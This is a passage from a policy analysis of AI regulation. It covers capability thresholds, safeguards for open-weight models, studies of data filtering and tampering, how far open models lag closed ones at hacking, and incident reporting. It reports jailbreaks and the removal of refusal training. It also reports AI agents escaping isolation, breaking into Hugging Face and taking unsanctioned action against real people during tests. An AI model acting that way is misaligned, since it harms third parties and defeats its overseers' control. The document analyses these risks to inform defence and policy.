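It is also unclear how much a given improvement means. Even a perfect model couldn't predict every token, because people could reasonably have written something else, and nobody knows how low the score can go. A model that went from 0.8 to 0.7 would have closed half the remaining gap if the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects smaller gains to correspond to larger increases in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score. If he is right, equally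 spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps in intelligence.

### Whether outsiders could check it

Anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power can run a text through it and read off the probabilities. An institute in Nairobi could check a Chinese developer's perplexity figure without asking the developer or its government. But perplexity is meant for the base model that pretraining produces, and a developer may publish only a later version trained to follow instructions. That training changes the probabilities, so the published model's perplexity may be a poor guide to the base model's.

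Outsiders can do much less with a closed model. They would need a service that gives the base model's probability for every token in a text they supply, and the developer may never offer the base model to anyone. In practice, the developer would have to run the test itself or let an inspector run it. The public also can't repeat OpenAI's published measurements, even on a model it has, because the test data is the company's private code.

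Companies normally want low perplexity, but if a low score can trigger a limit, a company near that limit would want its score to look higher. It could submit an earlier version of the model, or leave text like the test data out of pretraining and train on it later. An inspector could make this harder by testing on secret texts and checking training records. With open weights, the inspector can at least be sure which model the public received.

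### Training compute and direct tests

Laws often use training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, because developers can estimate it before training starts. Perplexity and direct tests of dangerous abilities can only be measured later, but they are closer to what regulators care about.

| Measure | When a developer has it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | More efficient training methods, better data and reasoning at run time |
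| Perplexity | During pretraining | Later training, tools and reasoning at run time |
| Direct tests | Once the model can attempt the tasks | Abilities that testers fail to draw out or don't think to look for |

If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, a compute threshold may no longer cover the model, but its perplexity will be the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, argued in a post quoted by thezvi that perplexity is directionally much better than compute because efficiency gains account for so much of the speed-up in AI research.

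The advantage of direct tests is that they concern the harm itself. The Frontier Model Forum describes a progression from cheap tests to expensive ones. A developer can first compare a new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model is more capable, experts can test whether it overcomes a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills. The most demanding tests simulate much of an attack and compare how far people get with and without the model.

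Comparing models on compute and perplexity is the easiest method to repeat in another country, but it can't show much about a model that is more advanced than all earlier ones. The simulation gives the best evidence but may need volunteers, a laboratory and months of work, which few institutes could manage for every release. So it makes sense to use compute and perplexity to decide which models to examine, and direct tests to decide what their developers must do. A low compute figure shouldn't exempt a model that has done badly in a direct test.

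### Testing the same model together

The obvious test of whether countries can measure capabilities the same way is for their institutes to evaluate the same model and compare results. UK AISI announced that it had begun joint testing with its American counterpart, but the announcement gave no results. The Network's July guide sets out methods but doesn't compare two institutes' scores for one model, so it is evidence that the members agree about good practice, not that they get the same results when they follow it.

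A joint test should be designed to find out why results differ. The institutes in Ottawa and Singapore could begin by marking the same saved set of answers. If their marks differed, the cause would be the marking. They could then each run the model with the same harness and settings. If those results differed, the cause would be chance or a difference in how they ran the model, and repeated trials would help to show which. Finally, each institute could try to get the best performance it could from the model within the same budget.

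If testers in Ottawa got 40% in the last round and testers in Singapore got 70% with the same model, averaging the two scores would be a mistake. Unless the Singapore testers tuned on the final questions or overlooked cheating, the model can evidently score 70%, and a regulator should assume that a capable attacker could find the same methods.

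## Which safeguards still work once the weights are public?

When tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to choose safeguards. Many of the usual ones run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply to copies of the model that people download and run themselves.

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help making a toxin. The company may have checked the person's identity before opening the account. An input classifier, a separate program that looks for dangerous requests, may block the question. If it doesn't, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. If the model answers, an output classifier can still stop the reply, and monitoring software may flag the account for sending twenty similar questions this week. Only the refusal training remains when someone runs a downloaded copy, and Casper and colleagues warn that users of open-weight models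 can disable it.

The table sorts the main safeguards by what happens to them when a developer publishes the weights.

| Safeguard | How it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The developer removes dangerous material before training, so the model doesn't learn it | Survives in every copy, but users may be able to teach the model the missing material or supply it with a question |
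| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Comes with every copy, but users can remove it |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs block dangerous prompts and replies | Work only where a host runs them |
| Account checks | The service checks who its customers are and may reserve some abilities for vetted ones | Work only on a hosted service |
| Usage monitoring | People or software look for signs of misuse across many requests | Works only on a hosted service |
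| Staged access | The developer starts with a few users and admits more as it learns | Ends with full publication |
| Protection of weights | Access limits and network security make theft harder | Pointless for the published model |
| Containment and monitoring during development | The developer isolates the model during training and testing, and watches what it does | Still protects the developer's own work, but has no effect on other people's copies |

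Safeguards on hosted models have improved. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An open-weight developer has to rely on the safeguards it built into the model.

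The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) gives examples of ways to limit a model's knowledge or abilities: filtering the training data, unlearning (further training meant to erase particular knowledge) and distillation. Of these, filtering has the most encouraging evidence for open-weight models.

### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model that had never learned dangerous biology would be harder to misuse. Researchers from EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents on topics related to biological threats.

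A program flagged every document that contained several terms from a list. The researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total, from the main body of training text. They tried two approaches for the smaller body of text used at the end of training. The stricter one again removed every flagged document, about 9%. The milder one used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless, so it removed about 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

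To avoid handling real weapons instructions, the researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. In the harder version of the test, which didn't show the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

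The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training (each step updates the weights once) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

Filtering also held up better than circuit breaking when the researchers trained the models further on harmless, unrelated text. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions stayed low. A hospital that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own records could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

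### What filtering did not prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. In tests, filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents together.

This may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right documents may not need a model to read them. But a novice may not know what to look for or how to combine what they find. Human experts search better than novices, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this with large models on complex tasks.

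Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. In other experiments, removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably stop models from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, while a model can produce toxic text without precise knowledge. Filtering might therefore keep a model from learning about a pathogen but do little to prevent harassment.

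The study tested only biology, and hacking knowledge would probably be harder to filter out. A model needs much of the same knowledge to find flaws in software as to repair them, so a developer that removed all of that knowledge would have trouble selling a coding model.

Even in biology, the resistance has limits. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which a small company could easily manage. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of further training could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting that data would probably stop a lone novice but not a government.

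The models were also small and not competitive with others of their size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and filtering may not work as well at that scale. O'Brien and colleagues add that their attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

### Later results on tamper resistance

Filtering may also remove only part of the knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. This reduced the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by 33%. For example, if guessing scores 25% and an unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would score 45%.

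Results for models trained on DNA or protein sequences are less encouraging. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, discusses open-weight models such as Evo 2, whose developers try to prevent misuse by excluding dangerous pathogens from the training data. Scale AI, which took part in the research, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such a model and that common techniques can recover it. On 26 October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models that found filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". One possible reason is that related organisms have similar sequences, so a model may learn a lot about an excluded virus from its harmless relatives.

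These results are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) describes the field's lack of reproducible and realistic evaluation as a crisis and offers a shared set of tests. It tests nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with extra defences. These are probably the 21 models whose weaknesses the University of Waterloo reported.

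The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also identifies a key gap in the evidence on how well these methods work in practice, even though large developers have begun to use them. OpenAI used some of them in gpt-oss. *Beyond the Binary* urges open-weight developers to build safeguards into the model itself, but describes the available approaches as early-stage and technically demanding.

A standard that only required a model to be "tamper-resistant" would be almost impossible to enforce. An enforceable standard would have to specify how much further training the model must withstand, on what data, with which tools, and what score counts as failure. The models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* could pass a test limited to further training but fail one that also gave them documents containing the filtered information.

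### Safeguards during development

Some safeguards protect people before anyone outside the company has used the model. On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a post about the challenges facing frontier AI organisations and the technical practices they most urgently need. AISI plans to develop these practices with industry and others. Agents in one of AISI's own routine hacking tests had recently taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

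The danger comes earlier than it used to because companies use their models internally before releasing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Filters on a public service do not stop an employee from misusing the model during such a period, someone from stealing it, or the model from doing harm on its own, which are risks that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns about.

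Four days after AISI's post, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. One of the agencies was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes some of the measures:

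- Give agents only the access they need, on machines that the organisation uses once and discards.
- Let agents connect only to approved addresses, through a gateway that somebody monitors.
- Restrict ways for an agent to keep running after it should have stopped, including copying model weights.
- Assess the risks before a training run, test or deployment, and start only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied.

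The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find mistakes in the controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes similar precautions. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. It has its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

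OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone, which failed in the Hugging Face incident. It also monitors all internal use of models that have tools. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in August that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough either. Both are right, because an agent can escape isolation, and even if monitoring then catches it, the agent may already have attacked someone.

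An open-weight developer can take all of these containment precautions before it publishes. If Z.ai trains an agent to find software flaws, its plan to release the weights later doesn't make the agent any less likely to break into another company during training. Exempting open-weight developers from containment would therefore make little sense, and containment doesn't stop them from publishing.

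The practices may become mandatory in Britain. On the day AISI published its post, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help protect organisations from loss of control over AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government had not yet worked out many of the details.

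### The EU's exemption from weight security

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories promise to protect these models against theft and unauthorised release until they publish the weights or securely delete them.

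According to the text reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the Code exempts a model from this duty if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. A model that only equals the best open one must still be protected, though people sometimes describe the exemption as covering that case too.

Suppose three companies have unreleased models that score 60, 70 and 80 on an agreed capability test, and the best open-weight model scores 55. All three companies must protect their weights. A fourth company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70.

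| Unreleased model's score | Best open model scores 55 | Best open model scores 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Must protect the weights | Exempt |
| 70 | Must protect the weights | Must protect the weights, because the models are equal |
| 80 | Must protect the weights | Must protect the weights |

The exemption is sensible within its limits. A thief gains little by stealing a model that scores 60 when a better one is free, so its developer would do more good by spending the security money elsewhere. The developer must still meet the Code's other commitments, including assessing risks and making them acceptable. It may also want to keep guarding the weights for commercial reasons.

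But the fourth company has changed a competitor's security duties without consulting anyone. The clause applies even if that company never signed the Code, never tested its model or released it illegally. Read literally, the clause might even cover a stolen model that someone posted online. A single careless release could lower the security required for every weaker model.

A single score can also hide differences in dangerous abilities. Suppose the open model's developer had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, while the company with the weaker model had not. The weaker model, which scores 60, could be worse at almost everything and still be more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen. The safest reading is that a model qualifies for the exemption only if it is weaker than the open model in every ability that could cause serious harm. Regulators would also have to compare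 the models at their strongest, after good elicitation, because a weak test could exempt a model that needs safeguards.

The exemption probably matters least to companies at the frontier. The company whose model scored 60 may be training another that will score 75. It will have to protect that model from the start, so it has good reason to keep its security staff.

### Prescribed measures or a safety case

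A safeguard standard can list measures that every developer must take, or it can require a result and let the developer choose the method. Under the second kind of standard, the developer could present a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context.

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories to the EU Code must reduce a model's systemic risks to an acceptable level before going further, which they might do, for example, by filtering training data or giving access in stages. The Code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), says this will often require at least state-of-the-art measures, unless something simpler can conclusively rule out the risk.

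Lists work well for containment. An inspector can check whether a training cluster has internet access or agents can reach unapproved addresses. A company with forty employees can follow the list without hiring people to write a long argument. Lists are also reasonable for weight security. These measures are much the same for open and closed developers before release.

Rules that require a particular safeguard work badly for decisions about release. A rule that required usage monitoring would exclude open weights, while a rule that required data filtering could be easy to satisfy without achieving much. One company might remove 8% of its documents after careful tests and another might delete a few dozen web pages, and both could say they had filtered. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at developers' public statements about filtering and found none that gave precise details of what the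 company had removed or how well the filtering had worked. A small company that adapts someone else's model can't filter the original training data.

A safety case gives open-weight developers a fairer chance, though they can't rely on account checks and monitoring as closed developers can. They will often have to argue that the model cannot provide serious help with causing harm, even after people modify it. AISI has published a template for part of this "inability" argument for hacking. The tampering tests in *Deep Ignorance* provide the kind of evidence the argument needs, since a model that resists many different attacks may really lack the knowledge.

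Nobody knows how good these arguments have to be. AISI has conceded that it is not yet possible to write full and correct safety cases for frontier AI, partly because researchers don't know how to specify the main claim or quantify their confidence in the arguments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds no stable scientific consensus on which to base risk management. A large company could use that uncertainty to overwhelm a small regulator with hundreds of pages, and a small company with a safe model might be unable to prove that it is safe.

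A mixed standard seems best for now. Every frontier developer would follow a list of required safeguards during development, then show that its chosen form of release keeps the remaining risk acceptably low. For open weights, the standard should name a minimum set of tampering tests, because otherwise a developer could test only against attacks its model resists.

### Duties on hosts and deployers

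A company that runs an open-weight model as a service can restore some of the safeguards lost when the developer published the weights. AISI lists several that a well-meaning host can use, including real-time monitors and separate access for vetted users. A law could require hosts of dangerous open-weight models to know their customers, run classifiers and respond to reports of misuse. It could also forbid them from offering versions with the safeguards removed.

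Every large host would need the same duties. If one cloud company closes an attacker's account, the attacker can open another with a competitor that offers an identical model. The developer of a closed model doesn't have this problem while it is the only company selling access. Hosts would probably have to share warnings about dangerous customers, which raises questions about privacy and mistaken bans.

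Businesses that build products on open models should have duties too, especially when they add tools. A company that connects web search to a filtered model may restore some of the knowledge the developer removed. The company should test the combined product, because the developer's tests cover only the model. Casper and colleagues say that building safeguards that resist both tampering and added tools is still an unsolved research problem.

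Duties on hosts cover a larger share of a model's users when the model is very large. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory for its weights alone, so most people will use it through a host. Muse Glimmer can run on a laptop without one. Even with a large model, a determined group can buy its own hardware or rent bare machines and install the model itself. The company renting out the machines may know who is paying, but it usually can't see the prompts without inspecting its customers' private work. Hosts in countries without these rules could also serve customers elsewhere.

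Hugging Face's security team turned to an open-weight model when closed models refused to help. If every host had to run strict filters, defenders without their own servers could no longer do this, so hosts would need a quick way to approve these defenders.

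## How long would a rule limited to closed models hold?

Suppose a law requires tests and safeguards only for closed models. In January, a company releases, with the required safeguards, a closed model that can break into corporate networks. In June, another company publishes the weights of a model that can do the same. The law has kept this ability from most attackers for five months, but it no longer can. It still covers any new abilities closed models have gained since January.

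The value of such a law therefore depends on how long open models take to match closed ones and what people do in that time. The US review framework of August 2026, which excludes open-weight models, is already a rule of this kind.

### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best models overall, on average, since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day in that period, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead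 in at least 5% of the recalculations.

That rule is generous to open models. Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6 and could have counted as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. If an open model had to outscore the closed one to count as level, the average lag would be six months.

Epoch AI also warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. But it adds that testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may degrade the models' performance and make the gap look larger than it is.

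The most careful estimate for hacking comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

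AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated corporate network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never been the best model at hacking. So the headline figure of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

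AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their abilities. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI warns against applying its estimate to other capabilities. Epoch AI has since found that open models lagged by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Neither estimate shows how far behind open models are in biology.

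### One model, three answers

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, shows how much the lag depends on the test. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily explain a difference that small. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has some interest in making GLM-5.3 sound dangerous, though not in making it sound as good as Mythos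 Preview.

However, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that, across a range of hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. This broad measure is probably the better guide for a regulator judging the general gap, but someone who wants to attack Chrome only needs a model that is good at that.

The newest general estimate of the lag is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, by then 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

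Estimates of how far older open models lagged also depend on the method. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, 71 days behind closed models at its release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a separate benchmark and finds that the model matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4 came out, whereas Raschka's index had it level with a much newer closed model.

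### What a few months mean in capability

Epoch AI says the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and other readings put the rate at about 15. At that rate, the best score rises about five points in four months. But Epoch AI directly measured an average gap of eight points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year. The generous rule for catching up explains at least part of the difference. A regulator who wants to know how much weaker open models are should use the eight-point gap.

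AISI tracks models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, and AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in 2026. If the length doubles every D months, the leading models can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as a model L months behind can. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that factor is 1.8 for a four-month lag and 2.8 for a seven-month lag.

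The table shows what this would mean if the best closed model could complete a ten-hour task.

| Doubling time | Open model four months behind | Open model seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 7.1 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.5 hours | 3.6 hours |

The calculation assumes steady growth and that open models follow the same path as closed ones, only later. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, well ahead of the trend. After a jump like that, an open model four months behind can trail by much more in ability than steady growth would imply. AISI also says it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the jump.

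Measuring the lag in months also leaves out cost. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek open-weight model 73%. On the harder network, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2–3, compared with $17–46 for OpenAI's model. An attacker could make at least 15 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of the most expensive OpenAI attempt, though a real network's defenders might detect the attack long before the fifteenth.

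### Marginal risk and the advice of 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step framework for deciding whether open models make a particular danger worse. It calls for researchers to measure marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. The framework predates the Firefox example used here.

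1. Identify the threat. A criminal reads a security fix that Mozilla has published for Firefox and attacks the flaw before users receive the update.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Experts could already do this, but Anthropic says a shortage of people skilled in reverse engineering held attackers back.
3. Examine the existing defences. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).
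4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, as Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report. A user only had to load a web page for an attacker to be able to read files on their computer.
5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.
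6. State the uncertainties. The experiment doesn't show how many criminals would do this or how they would get people to visit the page.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much open models added to the risk of most kinds of misuse. NTIA reached a similar conclusion that July. It advised the US government not to restrict open weights yet, but to collect and evaluate evidence on their risks and be ready to act, possibly by restricting some models later.

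This advice was reasonable at the time. Governments had little evidence of dangerous abilities in open models, and the best open models were only just catching up with GPT-4. Since then, AISI and CAISI have built much of the monitoring that NTIA wanted. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 before Moonshot published its weights and found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. A few weeks later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on at least one test. The evidence is much stronger than in 2024, but the governments collecting it still haven't agreed at what point they would act on it.

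The framework also implies that the first open model to reach a dangerous ability matters most. Once people can download GLM-5.3, for example, an equally capable open model adds little risk. A rule limited to closed models doesn't cover the first open model to reach a dangerous ability.

### Whether defenders can use the time

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Supporters of exempting open weights can argue that dangers appear in closed models months before they appear in open ones, so defenders can fix flaws before anyone can use an open model to exploit them. Opponents can cite the same lag to argue that a rule for closed models only postpones the danger by a few months. Who is right depends on how fast defences spread and whether the lag is stable.

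Defenders with early access have found many flaws. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). An earlier Claude model had led to 22 security fixes.

A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper on 13 large American companies that got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme for defenders. The companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies, but only about 40% more than expected from a comparison with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, so even the smaller figure may partly reflect how good their security teams already were.

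Most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Security teams often have to test a patch for crashes before installing it, and many patches require taking a system offline. Some software, such as a browser, can update itself overnight, but a hospital may not be able to turn off its records system to install a patch. *A year to fix security* argues that AI can now find and fix flaws quickly enough, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes.

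Fixes can also help attackers, because a published patch shows where the flaw was. In the tests that Axios describes, Mythos worked from the patch and produced its first proof of concept for attacking a Windows flaw within 31 minutes. The longest of its eight full Windows exploits took 5.7 hours. The 271 repairs in Firefox 150 protect people who install it but may expose people who don't. The more flaws defenders fix during the preparation time, the more patches attackers will be able to study with an open model once it catches up.

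*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an argument Lambert had made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April. His reason was that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and little seemed to have changed after its release. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. Lambert largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and he concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how people work with software.

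The wave of disclosures doesn't show that open models caused more attacks, because defenders with closed models were also finding flaws. But the calm before October is weak evidence for Lambert's original claim, because Glasswing companies had already been using Mythos Preview for months when GLM-5.3 came out. If Mythos had been open-weight in April, attackers would have had it at the same time as defenders.

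### Whether the lag will last

On AISI's tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models by six to ten months. By mid-2026, the lag had shrunk to four to seven months. On Epoch AI's general index, it grew slightly, from an average of three months up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Defenders can't use these figures to set a date to plan around.

Companies' decisions can also change the lag. In August, Axios reported that some American laboratories were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese laboratories were training open models to be better at hacking. In November, OpenAI advanced the closed frontier again with GPT‑6 Cyber, which it offers to selected defenders. China's draft export controls could lengthen the lag by keeping its largest models from foreign users, and distillation could shorten it.

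A rule limited to closed models may also shorten the lag between closed and open-weight models. If a 30-day review had delayed the closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, and nothing else had changed, K3.1 Pro would have been 34 days behind at release instead of 64. Defenders would have lost almost half their preparation time if only the government's testers could use the closed model during the review, but none if defenders could use it too.

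Suppose a hospital needs nine months to find, test and install the fixes for a new kind of attack. It is exposed for three months if the lag is six months, and for seven if the lag is two, even though the closed developer has followed every rule. Testing open models before publication could give the hospital more time, but only if their developers had to delay releasing any model that failed.

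## What must be reported, by whom and how fast?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Common Dreams. California requires frontier model developers to report critical safety incidents. But on 10 August a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

People learned about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI both chose to publish what they knew. Reporting rules are meant for cases in which a company would prefer not to disclose what it knows.

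### The parts of a reporting rule

Suppose an AI agent at a payroll company emails staff records to a stranger. A narrow definition of an incident might cover this only if somebody was injured or lost a lot of money. A broader definition might also cover near misses, such as a filter blocking the same email. Severity levels then determine how quickly an incident must be reported, since a report of leaked staff records can wait longer than a report of a failing power grid.

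The rule also has to specify who must report. The payroll company can see that the records are gone, the company hosting the model may have logs of what the agent did, and the developer may know that the same model has done this elsewhere. What to report also depends on who receives it. A regulator may want to know why the safeguards failed, while the staff mainly need to know that a stranger has their bank details.

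A reporting rule should specify when the deadline starts as well as how long it is. If the payroll company finds the email in March and the developer learns in May that its model sent it, a deadline of "three days after discovery" could fall in either month, depending on whose discovery counts. The rule should also specify who may read the report and when the developer must add to it, because nobody is likely to understand the cause in the first few days.

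### Four sets of rules

The table compares the EU's Code of Practice, two American state laws and the common reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet a duty in the AI Act | Law | Law from 1 January 2027 | None |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury from tampering with weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Same as California | An event in which an AI system causes harm |
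| Near misses | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident | No duty | No duty | A separate category, called hazards |
| Who reports | Developers that have signed | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Whoever adopts the format |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state office that oversees the act | No fixed recipient |
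| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | None |
| Detail | Chain of events, harm and response, then a root cause analysis | Date, reasons the incident qualifies and a short description | Little more than a date and a summary | A common format |

The European Commission's Code sets its deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The deadline for infrastructure is probably shorter than for a death because a failing power grid can still endanger many more people.

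The Code also has the most demanding follow-up requirements. A developer must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep its records for at least five years. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

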